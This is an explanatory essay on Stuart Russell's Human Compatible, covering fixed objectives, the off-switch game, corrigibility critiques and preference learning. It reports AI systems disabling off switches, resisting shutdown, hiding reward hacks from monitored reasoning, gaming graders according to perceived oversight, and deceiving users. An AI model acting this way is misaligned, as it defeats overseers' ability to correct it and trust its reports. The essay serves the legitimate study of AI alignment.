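# Stuart Russell's Human Compatible: the case against fixed objectives and three principles for beneficial machines

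## Why Russell says machines should not be given fixed objectives

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* is about how people might keep control of machines that make better decisions than humans do. Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook used at more than 1,300 universities. Viking published *Human Compatible* in the United States in October 2019, and Allen Lane published it in Britain the same year. Russell wrote it for general readers but hoped it would also persuade specialists to rethink the assumptions of their field. Penguin reissued it in the UK in 2023 with an afterword on developments since the first edition.

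The last section of the textbook's 1995 edition, "What If We Do Succeed?", reached no firm conclusion. By 2013 Russell had decided that its title was possibly the most important question facing humanity. Human Compatible answers that AI researchers have defined success wrongly, so better engineering could produce worse results.

### The standard model

Early AI researchers defined a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Machines have no objectives of their own, so people fix an objective in advance and the machine optimizes it. Russell calls this approach the standard model.

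Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes several forms of the scheme. In search, a programmer supplies a cost for each action and a test for the goal, and the program finds the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, the programmer supplies a reward function and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The system learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Control theorists, who design the systems that steer jumbo jets and run insulin pumps, minimize a cost that measures deviation from desired behaviour. Economists design policies to maximize the utility of individuals, the welfare of groups or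 the profit of firms. In all of these fields a person writes the function, and the mathematics makes no allowance for the function being wrong.

### From a wrong objective to a loss of control

Russell sees very little chance that anyone can specify objectives for the real world completely and correctly. In simulated chess the objective is complete, because the player is only after checkmate and the rules settle what can happen. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) explains that whoever writes a reward function for the real world would have to include every goal, subgoal, exception and caveat, weigh each correctly, and know what the right ones are in the first place. Any concern the function leaves out has a weight of exactly zero. For example, if a delivery system scores its plans only by travel time, a plan that crosses a school playground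 beats one that goes round it, even if it saves just one second. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his family to the wish.

A human servant given Midas's order would probably ask what he meant, but a machine built on the standard model would not, because its objective is fixed by design. The mathematician Norbert Wiener saw the danger in 1960, after Arthur Samuel's checkers program had learned to outplay Samuel. He wrote that if people cannot interfere effectively with a machine, they had better be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want. Making the machine more intelligent does not remove the danger. In the standard model, more intelligence means more success at the stated objective, so every improvement makes the machine more likely to achieve a wrong one.

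Russell summarizes the next step in the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Suppose a robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not, and there is a 3% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. While the switch works, no plan can have an expected score above 0.97, but a plan that begins by disabling the switch can score close to 1. The gain is small, but nothing in the objective counts against disabling the switch, so the robot disables it, even though nobody has given it an instinct for self-preservation. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, something a machine pursues because it helps with almost any objective. Russell expects a sufficiently capable machine to acquire physical and computing resources for the same reason. The example assumes that the robot can represent its own switch, foresee that someone may use it, and prevent that, so the argument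 concerns machines well beyond those of 2019.

From there, humans could easily lose control altogether, a risk Russell calls the gorilla problem. Some ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the human line. Gorillas' survival now depends on human decisions, even though few people wish them harm. Humans who build machines more intelligent than themselves risk ending up in the same position. Alan Turing said much the same in a 1951 radio talk, predicting that at some stage people would have to "expect the machines to take control." Russell adds a mechanism, in which the conflict starts when people try to correct an objective that a machine is already pursuing.

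Russell thinks AI researchers borrowed a definition of rationality that does not suit machines. Aristotle held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. Philosophers and economists built on this until a rational person was one whose actions could be expected to achieve that person's objectives. The definition is reasonable for people, because they are entitled to pursue their own ends. In the 1940s and 1950s, AI researchers applied it to machines. Russell argues in an essay that machines have no such entitlement and should pursue *our* objectives. Because those objectives are in people's heads, a machine has to start out unsure of them and learn them from what people do, as the book's three principles set out. The standard model, in which a machine is given a fixed objective, is then a special case that applies only if someone manages to write the objective down in full,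 which is unlikely.

### A misplaced penalty at Google

A recent episode shows the first half of this argument at work on a small scale. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, the working that a model sets down before it answers. A shortcut here, or "reward hack", is a solution that collects the reward without doing the task as intended. (Anca Dragan had earlier worked with Russell on the theory behind his alternative.)

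Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in part in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that over the course of training, talk of hacking in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the grading process could no longer see the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

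The engineers wanted the model to take fewer shortcuts, but the function they wrote unintentionally penalized it for mentioning them, so training taught it to mention them less. This is a small example of the Midas problem, and Google cites it to explain why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The episode is weak evidence for the later steps of Russell's argument, because the run was small and did not involve a production model, and nothing in it resisted correction. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon itself did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it did try to game its grading.

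### Reviewers and objections

The press mostly liked the book. Ian Sample in the *Guardian* called it the year's most important book on AI, and Richard Waters in the *Financial Times* praised its rigour. James McConnachie in the *Times* of London was less enthusiastic, finding the technical parts too difficult and the philosophical ones too easy.

David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, wrote the most hostile of the prominent reviews, for *Nature*. He credited Russell with a "major stride" in AI studies and an incisive treatment of AI's misuses. But in extracts on the review site Book Marks, he objects that Russell reduces intelligence to instrumental rationality, meaning skill at choosing means, and then all but admits that intelligence involves more than this. Leslie struggled to see any intelligence in the book's hypothetical geoengineering machine, which asphyxiates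 humanity while making the oceans less acidic. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued similarly in the *New York Times* that a machine with general intelligence would be "tempered by the common sense, values and social judgment" that such intelligence requires.

Russell's definition of intelligence separates understanding what people care about from acting on it, whereas both critics assume that the two go together. Ordinary life suggests that Russell is right, since a good swindler understands his victim's wishes very well without serving them. Similarly, a machine could predict that people will suffocate and carry on because its objective has no term for suffocation. Leslie has a fair point that "intelligence" in everyday use means more than it does in Russell's definition, which is loose enough to cover a bacterium swimming towards glucose. But every step of Russell's argument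 still holds if "intelligent" is replaced with "very effective at achieving its objective".

Evidence since 2019 partly supports each side. Mitchell was right that general ability would bring a lot of common sense with it. A current language model, asked about the ocean scheme, can point out without help that it would cause suffocation. But a model may not act on such knowledge. *Why do models task game*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, examined why models score well on tasks without doing what the user intended, including whether they simply misread the request. The behaviour of one model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, changed with its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability, and whether partial success earned points. If the model were only misunderstanding the user, its behaviour would not vary with the grader's ability. However, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*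 (Cawley, 2026) reports a finding that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Better training therefore seems to reduce the problem, at least where testers know what to look for. This is more encouraging than Russell's argument would suggest, though common sense alone was not enough and the improvement took deliberate work.

Leslie and Mitchell also doubted that superhuman machines would arrive. Russell had already answered such doubts in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, where he asked what evidence could show that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He attributed the denials to tribalism among AI researchers, who reflexively defend their field against perceived attacks, and he thought it odd to defend AI by insisting that it would fail. The doubt looks less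 plausible now that general-purpose models write software, prove new theorems and work through long tasks unaided, and it is hard to predict where their progress will stop.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a more practical objection in "Russell's Human Compatible", a 2020 review on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Russell guesses that superintelligent AI is "say eighty years" away, a more conservative estimate than the typical researcher's, and says that the need for several major breakthroughs leaves some breathing space. Yet he asks engineers for an enormous change now. They are to stop building systems around simple objectives, such as a navigation device that minimizes travel time, and build ones that infer what people everywhere care about and base every automated decision on that. Hanson thought it far too early to ask for this, because nobody knew how such distant systems would be organized.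 They might turn out to be many small services, none able to do much damage. Engineers have usually waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how to stop it failing, and he compared Russell's warning to a warning about nuclear weapons in the year 1500.

The book offers a reply of sorts by comparing the problem to an asteroid. If astronomers found one on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would say it was too soon to worry, because when to start depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the trouble arrives. Hanson's answer, a strong one in 2020, was that an asteroid has a known path and date, while Russell could offer only some "thing" that would "interact" with people at some point.

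The case for waiting is much weaker now, mainly because the estimate of eighty years has shrunk. In written testimony to the US Senate (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023), Russell reported that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the previous year felt that artificial general intelligence was much closer than they had estimated. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had previously estimated thirty to fifty years or longer and now estimated five to twenty. Russell himself still believed that several conceptual breakthroughs were missing, including a way for systems to plan over long periods, and said that language models could not reliably add long numbers. Neither weakness is much of a barrier in late 2026. Waiting for more information, as Hanson advised, would have used up a large part of the time available.

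But the same progress is awkward for Russell. He had counted on having time to rebuild the field's foundations, and developers have spent that time scaling up a different kind of system. Hanson's other claim, that people thinking this far ahead would misjudge what the machines would look like, holds up rather well. The typical machine in the book is given an objective, whereas the machines that arrived first learned to imitate people.

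### Do language models fit the standard model?

A large language model is first trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing. Its objective at this stage is to minimize prediction error, which doesn't specify what the finished system should bring about in the world. In his Senate testimony, Russell treated this stage as imitation learning, in which one system learns to copy the behaviour of another. People write with purposes, such as persuading a reader, winning office or getting someone to marry them. Russell thought it reasonable to expect a model that copies their writing to pick up these purposes too, as separate "modes" that something in a conversation switches on. He compared this to the way a model trained on mixed text learns to keep French and English apart. His example was Sydney, a version of GPT-4 inside Microsoft's Bing search engine, which declared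 its love for the journalist Kevin Roose and urged him for pages to leave his wife.

If this is right, language models are in one respect a worse case than the one in the book. Midas knew what he had wished for, but with language models, Russell told the senators, "we don't even know what their objectives are." Human goals are also the wrong ones for a machine to have on its own account. It is fine for a machine to help a user become rich, but not for it to seek wealth and power for itself. The evidence that models had acquired goals was thin, however. A model with no lasting aim could have produced Sydney's messages by continuing a love scene in the usual way. When CNN (2023) asked Russell about the models that May, he said, "We don't know if they reason," and he said the same about whether they had goals of their own.

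After the imitation stage, training returns to the standard model. People rank a model's answers, the developer fits a measure of quality to the rankings, and further training pushes the model towards answers that score well on it. A program now estimates the objective from human judgments, where before a programmer typed it in, but the estimate can still be wrong in the way that Midas's wish was wrong. Google's misplaced penalty came from this kind of training. Russell's original argument therefore covers the part of the process where developers reward a model for results. For the imitation stage he needs a second argument, about goals that nobody chose, and that one still rests largely on conjecture. Imitation can also help, since the human writing that might give a model unwanted goals also gives it the common sense that Mitchell was counting on.

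By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI had scrapped the model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a summary of the interview in InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell said that he had first spoken of aligning a machine's goals with human ones in 2014 and now regretted it. People take "alignment" to mean building a machine that knows exactly what they want and helps them get it, which he considers unattainable. He also objects to treating alignment as something done once, before leaving the system to run. He wanted governments to certify models before release, as they do airliners, instead of the slower pace of development that Anthropic's leaders had proposed.

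*Human Compatible* argues that nobody can give a machine a complete account of what people want. It proposes machines that would work safely without one.

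## Making a machine unsure of its objective so that it accepts correction

Russell's alternative to the standard model rests on three principles. He intends them as guidance for AI designers, not as laws to code into machines.

The first principle gives the machine a single objective: to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. Preferences include everything a person might care about, however far in the future. Russell suggests imagining two films, each showing in full a life you might lead. You have a preference if you could say which life you would rather have. The principle rules out giving a machine interests of its own, such as survival. A robot might still protect itself because its owner would not want to pay for repairs, but a built-in goal of surviving would add an incentive that could conflict with what people want.

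Under the second principle, the machine starts out uncertain what human preferences are. This rules out a fixed objective, which a machine would keep pursuing even as people shouted that it was about to destroy the world.

The third principle makes human behaviour the ultimate source of information about human preferences, which rules out a list of values drawn up by the designers. When people ask Russell whose values he would put into the machine, he often has to explain that he would put in nobody's, because the machine would learn a separate model of each person's preferences. It should learn what people want without copying what they do. If an official takes bribes to pay for his children's education, the machine should conclude that he cares about his children's future, and should look for ways to help without harming anyone else.

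### The assistance game

Russell and his colleagues express the principles mathematically as an assistance game, which they first published as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In the simplest version, described in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on the state of the world, what each of them does, and the human's preferences (usually written θ), which only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior probability for each possible θ. Whenever the human acts, the robot multiplies the probability of each θ by the chance that someone with those preferences would have acted that way, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It chooses the actions with the highest expected payoff under the updated probabilities.

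Since both players want the same outcome, the human has a reason to teach the machine. In Russell's paperclip game, a paperclip is worth between nothing and a dollar to Harriet, and a staple is worth the rest of the dollar. Her robot, Robbie, at first treats every split as equally likely. Harriet chooses whether to make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie then chooses whether to make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

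Suppose a paperclip is worth 45¢ to Harriet and a staple 55¢. On her own she would make two staples, worth $1.10. But Robbie would respond to two staples by making 90 more, and 92 staples are worth $50.60. If she makes one of each, Robbie makes 50 of each, and the total is worth $51. By giving up ten cents at the start, Harriet ends up forty cents better off. Robbie doesn't learn her exact valuation, but it learns enough to make the choice she wants.

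Uncertainty about preferences changes what a machine does only if the machine can learn more. Suppose Robbie thinks a hotel is equally likely to be worth +60 or −40 to Harriet, and cannot find out which. The average is +10, so Robbie books the room, just as it would if its designers had fixed the value at +10. Most AI research leaves out uncertainty about the objective, which does no harm when no further evidence can arrive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that an off switch changes the situation, because a person's decision to press it is evidence about what that person wants.

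### The off-switch game

The logician Moshe Vardi proposed giving a robot the goal of fetching the coffee *while not disabling the off switch*. Russell replies that a capable robot would find a loophole, such as surrounding the switch with a moat full of piranhas. He wants the machine to have its own reason to leave the switch alone, which the off-switch game provides.

In the book's version, Robbie is thinking of booking Harriet an expensive hotel. The value of the booking to her, u, could be anything from −40 to +60, with every value equally likely. Robbie has three options:

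- It can book at once. The average of u is +10, so this is worth +10.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell Harriet its plan and wait. Harriet knows u, so she lets Robbie go ahead if u is positive and switches it off if u is negative. There is a 60% chance that u is positive, and in that case it averages +30. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = +18.

Waiting is best. Its expected value is 8 higher than that of booking because it lets Harriet veto a bad booking. There is a 40% chance that the booking is bad, and a bad booking would be worth −20 to her on average.

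The same holds for any prior. When Harriet decides, the payoff is u if u is positive and 0 otherwise, or max(u, 0). This is always at least as large as both u and 0, so its average, E[max(u, 0)], is at least max(E[u], 0), which is what Robbie expects to get by choosing for itself. If Robbie gives some probability to u being positive and some to u being negative, waiting is strictly better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average.

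The argument requires Robbie to treat the use of the switch as an informed choice. If waiting meant that lightning would shut Robbie down 40% of the time regardless of u, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Robbie would do better to book at once.

### When the person makes mistakes

Russell admits that assuming humans are rational is like an engineer assuming a beam is perfectly rigid, and probably worse, since people are not close to rational. Suppose Harriet gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever is at stake. She then approves a good booking with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth 18(1 − e) − 8e, or 18 − 26e. This is more than 10 only while e is below about 0.31. Waiting is therefore still better for Robbie when Harriet makes a good deal of errors, but only because Robbie is so unsure about the hotel. The table repeats the calculation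 for two more confident versions of Robbie.

| What Robbie thinks the hotel is worth | Book at once | Ask first, if Harriet never errs | Error rate above which asking is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to +90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| 0 to +60 | 30 | 30 | 0% |

Russell accepts this pattern. A self-driving car should not let a naughty two-year-old switch it off on a freeway, and a robot should bother a busy person less when it is fairly sure of the answer.

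In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth cautions that a machine may ask for a person's decision without obeying it. The middle row of the table is his example. If Harriet errs 2% of the time, waiting for her decision is worth slightly less than 40, so Robbie books without asking. If Robbie could hear her answer and still do as it liked, it would lose nothing by listening, but it would book the hotel even if she refused. Lowering the error rate does not remove the problem, because for any rate above zero there is a level of confidence at which Robbie stops deferring.

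Neth accepts that ignoring Harriet can be sensible if Robbie's prior is sensible. But Russell made the machine uncertain because nobody can write down the right objective, and Neth suspects that the right prior is just as hard to write down.

Neth also doubts that machines will always value information. The theorem about free information assumes that a machine maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating takes more computation than any realistic machine can do, and a machine that expects to update badly may do better by not asking. This seems the lesser worry, at least for a very uncertain machine, because its updating would have to be quite poor to cancel a gain as large as the one in the top row. Neth's broader point, that assumptions strong enough to prove much may describe machines that will never exist, is harder to answer.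 Russell partly concedes this in the book, where he calls "provably beneficial" AI an aspiration rather than a promise.

### When the machine is wrong or knows more

The bottom row of the table shows the most dangerous case. Robbie is certain that Harriet will not dislike the hotel, so it expects to gain nothing by asking her, and even the slightest inconvenience in asking is enough to make it book at once. If Robbie is mistaken and the true value is −40, Harriet would want to stop it, but Robbie has no reason to ask her first.

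Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed cases of this kind, in which a programmer's error in the machine's model of human rewards removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. A machine is "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists the usual conditions, which include shutting down when someone presses the shutdown button and neither preventing nor causing the press. Carey's four scenarios violate such conditions, according to *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked. He would prefer shutdown to depend on something much smaller than a whole prior, such as one short module that engineers have checked.

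*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, accepts that this is a real problem but notes that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly. That is true, but an off switch is meant for cases where something else has already failed, and in Carey's cases the error that makes the machine dangerous also makes it ignore the switch.

A machine may also bypass the switch because it knows something the human does not. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a version of the off-switch game by Garber and colleagues in which private information can lead even a machine that shares the human's goals to resist shutdown. For example, in a variation on the hotel case, suppose Robbie can see whether a booking is refundable, while only Harriet knows whether her trip is likely to go ahead, and they cannot tell each other. All four combinations are equally likely. The booking is worth −60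 to Harriet if it is non-refundable and the trip is off, and +20 otherwise.

If Robbie always asks, Harriet has to refuse whenever her trip is in doubt, because the average of +20 and −60 is negative. She then misses the refundable rooms as well, and the policy is worth 10 on average. If Robbie books refundable rooms without asking and asks only about the others, the average rises to 15. Robbie skips Harriet's approval for her benefit, but to her it looks the same as a robot that ignores her. Here Robbie could solve the problem by mentioning the refund, if it had a way to do so, but a machine that knows far more than its user may have too much to explain.

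Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses a game of this type by ranking a small set of safety goals, including a working off switch, strictly above the machine's task, rather than relying on uncertainty about preferences. This brings back a few narrow objectives that people fix in advance.

### What happens when the machine has finished learning

The off-switch game lasts for one decision, and Harriet's answer is Robbie's only source of information. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts, Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues warned that a machine with another way to get the same information might prefer to disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

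Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, developed this point into a general objection called the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them correct it, but it has a stronger reason to study them until it is no longer unsure. Suppose Robbie watches Harriet travel for a year and concludes that the hotel is worth between 25 and 35 to her. Booking and asking are now each worth 30 on average. If Robbie cannot narrow the range any further, it can treat the average as a fixed objective. At that point, Yudkowsky writes, the machine "would have no further reason to 'defer' to us."

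Russell raises the same question in the book and agrees that Robbie will eventually stop deferring, which he says can happen in two ways. If Robbie's prior gave some probability, however small, to Harriet's true preferences, Robbie becomes certain of the right answer, and she never wants to switch it off. If the prior left them out, Robbie becomes certain of a wrong answer, usually the closest one it could consider. For example, if Robbie assumes that Harriet values paperclips at between 25¢ and 75¢ but she really values them at 12¢, it will settle on 25¢. On a larger scale, a machine managing the climate might include sea level and rainfall in its model of what people care about but leave out the colour of the sky, in which case it would turn the sky orange if that improved the others slightly.

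Russell's remedy is for the machine never to rule out a logically possible preference. It should also allow for the possibility that its list of things people care about is incomplete. When nothing on the list explains a choice Harriet makes, the machine should infer that something is missing and try to identify it. Russell knew of no working system of this kind in 2019.

Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at Russell's research centre, defended this position in his Alignment Newsletter in October 2019. He argued that if the machine's beliefs are correct, it will know that people dislike being killed and like being happy by the time it has nothing left to learn, and it should then act well without supervision. Yudkowsky's and Carey's objections therefore matter only if nobody can give the machine even a reasonable prior, which Shah considered a strong claim. He was also not very worried about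 a machine that disables its switch in order to learn, because the result would hardly be a catastrophe if the machine did nothing else until it understood why people wanted to stop it.

With Russell's expanding prior, the machine would start with simple hypotheses and add more complicated ones as the simple ones failed. Shah thought this could work in principle but might take too much computation, and that it was unclear how it would handle changing preferences. He added that a machine with a good prior could still go wrong if its model of how behaviour reflects preferences was wrong.

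Alex Turner, who had spent two summers at the same centre, argued in *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* (2019) that a better prior does not change the basic sequence, in which the machine works out how a person would behave, updates, and then no longer accepts correction. He allowed that this might be fine if one were really confident that a person's behaviour reveals their true preferences. But he worried that too many components had to be "right enough", including the machine's account of human error and its way of identifying which object in the world is the person it serves.

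Turner preferred a machine that estimates how highly a person would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimated rating. He expected mistakes in such a machine to make it less useful but not turn it against people. A commenter replied that someone would still have to specify what thinking at length means.

Shah is right that a machine with accurate beliefs would not need an off switch. But nobody can check from outside whether a machine has accurate beliefs, and one that is confidently wrong would be just as sure of itself. Russell's remedy of ruling nothing out lets the machine learn the truth eventually, but a small probability that a plan is bad does little to make it ask before it acts. Suppose Robbie gives a 99% chance to a plan being worth +50 to Harriet and a 1% chance to its being worth −10. With enough evidence, Robbie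 could still discover that she hates the plan, but asking her is better than going ahead only if she errs less than about 0.2% of the time.

### Correcting a mistaken robot in one move

A small probability can be enough if the person is able to send a clear signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, illustrate this with an example in which a person and a robot build a shape out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person will add one more, followed by the robot. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, but the robot initially gives it a probability of only 20%.

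The person puts a block at the side. A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from what they do, assumes she is acting as if she were alone. Someone building A would always make this move, and someone building B would make it half the time. The probability of A rises only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third, so the robot finishes B. If she had put the block on top, the robot would have ruled out A. Whenever the robot's starting probability for A is below a third, she can do nothing to get the shape she wants.

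Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes instead that she chooses her move with its reaction in mind. Someone who wanted B could just as easily put a block on top and avoid any confusion, so a block at the side must mean she wants A. If the person is perfectly rational, this one move makes the robot certain of A, as long as it started with a probability above zero.

They prove that a single round of such reasoning gives the best possible strategies for a whole class of assistance games. Finding the best strategies normally takes far too long to do while a robot is working, but for these games the computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals and actions. In this class, the person has a move for every goal that signals only that goal, and loses nothing by making it. The paperclip game does not qualify, because Harriet had to give up ten cents to send her signal. The proof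 also assumes that both players are perfectly rational, that the person knows the robot's prior, and that the true goal is on the robot's list.

"Corrigible" here means only that the person can steer the robot to any goal on its list. The model has no off switch, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method only on the block-building task. The method can also backfire when the person is not trying to teach. A person who wants B and isn't thinking about the robot will put her block at the side half the time, and the robot will then build A. The ordinary robot, which began by giving B an 80% chance, would have built B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have raised this kind of concern, but reply that their robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives a person who understands it more control over the result.

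## Learning what people want from what they do

The two robots in the block-building example saw the same move but drew different conclusions because they assumed different things about how the person had chosen it. Any machine that follows Russell's third principle has to assume something about how people choose their actions.

### What counts as behaviour

In a 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Russell took human behaviour to mean "everything humans do and have done in the past." This includes choices, books, films and broadcasts. It also includes silence, since someone who ignores a question may resent being asked. In his summary of the book, Rohin Shah also mentions research on inferring preferences from the state of the world. For example, if a footpath bends round a flower bed, a robot can infer that people wanted to spare the flowers, even if it never saw anyone walk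 there.

In the standard model, a request such as "fetch me a coffee" becomes the machine's whole objective. Russell treats it as behaviour that gives a small clue to a much larger set of preferences. Robbie can infer that Harriet would rather have coffee than not, but not that she wants it no matter what it takes. Robbie can also infer something about her beliefs because, as Shah explains, people ask for coffee only if they think there is some nearby at a reasonable price. If they are at a desert petrol station that has run out, and the next town is 250 miles away, Harriet's belief was wrong, and Robbie should offer her tea instead of going there for coffee.

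The philosopher Paul Grice studied how listeners work out what a speaker leaves unsaid. For example, someone who asks whether you can pass the salt wants you to pass it. Russell's colleague Bob Wilensky faced the same problem with the Unix Consultant, a program that helped people manage their computers. A user who asks for more disk space does not want the program to delete every file, although that would meet the request.

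### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward function and looks for the behaviour that maximizes reward. The machine updates its probabilities just as the robot does in an assistance game.

To learn what people want from what they do, a machine needs a model of how people turn preferences into actions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common one, Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that a person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(b × value), where b measures how reliably she picks what she values. At b = 0 she chooses at random, and as b grows she comes closer to always choosing the option she values most.

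Suppose Robbie thinks it equally likely that Harriet values coffee at 2 and tea at 0, or the reverse. She picks coffee. What Robbie should conclude depends on b:

| b | Chance of picking coffee if she prefers coffee | Chance of picking coffee if she prefers tea | Probability that she prefers coffee, once she has picked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
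| −1 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

A negative b describes someone who tends to pick what she likes less. Watching her for longer does not correct a wrong value of b. If she picks coffee again, the 0.88 in the top row rises to 0.98, and the 0.12 in the bottom row falls to 0.02.

Robbie could try to learn b along with Harriet's tastes. Suppose it starts by giving b = 1 and b = −1 equal probability. A coffee lover with b = 1 and a tea lover with b = −1 both pick coffee 88% of the time, so Robbie can't tell them apart however many orders it sees. After a year it can predict Harriet's orders very well, but it still gives a 50% probability that she likes coffee.

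### Why behaviour is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's mistakes. For any reward function, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour. Even a machine that could predict someone perfectly could not determine from her behaviour what she wanted. Whatever it did, its loss would be at least half the worst possible under some reward function consistent with the evidence.

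Scientists facing many explanations usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and found that preferring the simplest does not help here. Several absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. One is that Harriet wants nothing and would behave the same way whatever the rewards. Another is that she wants only to perform each action at the moment she performs it. Whatever the true explanation is, reversing both her wants and her way of choosing gives another of about the same length.

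Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they do not prove, that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to describe human error in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of how people choose would have to include such differences. The machine therefore needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. It cannot learn these from observation alone. People must share some of them, because they often agree about one another's motives.

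When the interviewer raised this result, Russell answered with the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov. It is logically possible that Kasparov wanted to lose every game, chose so badly that he kept playing winning moves, and expressed his misery by jumping for joy. Russell thinks this kind of interpretation makes the word "preference" meaningless. He proposes assuming a minimal rationality, in which people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. Someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the money. A machine can start from such easy cases and work towards harder ones.

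This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann ask for, and Russell said that he and Armstrong did not "radically disagree". For Harriet's coffee, it rules out b = −1, so Robbie at least gets the direction right. It helps less with hard choices. Lee Sedol made losing moves at Go against the program AlphaGo, and a machine that assumed he played perfectly would infer that he wanted to lose. To avoid this error, it needs a model of which moves people find difficult. Some easy choices also mislead. A smoker who wants to quit may accept a cigarette, which minimal rationality would count as a preference for smoking, though she would call it weakness. Asking her helps, but her answer is also behaviour that the machine has to interpret.

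Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest treating many mistakes as the result of using limited time and attention sensibly. A machine that did so would have fewer kinds of error to consider, and would give more weight to decisions that people had thought about for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann had looked at related ideas and expected them to be extremely difficult to apply. The approach seems better suited to Lee Sedol than to the smoker, because the smoker's problem is not a lack of time to think.

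### Plans, moods and memories

Russell thinks people depart from rationality most by acting inside layers of commitments. He was giving the interview because he had agreed to, and he had agreed because he had written a book. He had not weighed it against trading stocks on his phone or protesting about climate change. A perfectly rational person would choose the signals to some 600 muscles that gave the best results for the rest of time, which is impossible to compute. A machine that ignored these commitments would infer that Russell had considered all those alternatives and rejected them. To learn what he wants, a machine has to work out which plan he is in the middle of and which few options he is choosing between.

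Emotion can also make it harder to infer what people want from what they do. People who lose their temper do things they later regret, so a machine should not treat an angry act as a considered choice. Yet the anger itself is good evidence that something matters to them.

Robbie may also have to choose between one person's conflicting preferences. A woman may enjoy a holiday hour by hour but remember it badly because it ended with a missed flight. When planning her next trip, Robbie could aim for pleasant hours or pleasant memories. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called these the concerns of the experiencing self and the remembering self. Robbie could learn what each self prefers by observing her more closely, but it still wouldn't know which self to serve.

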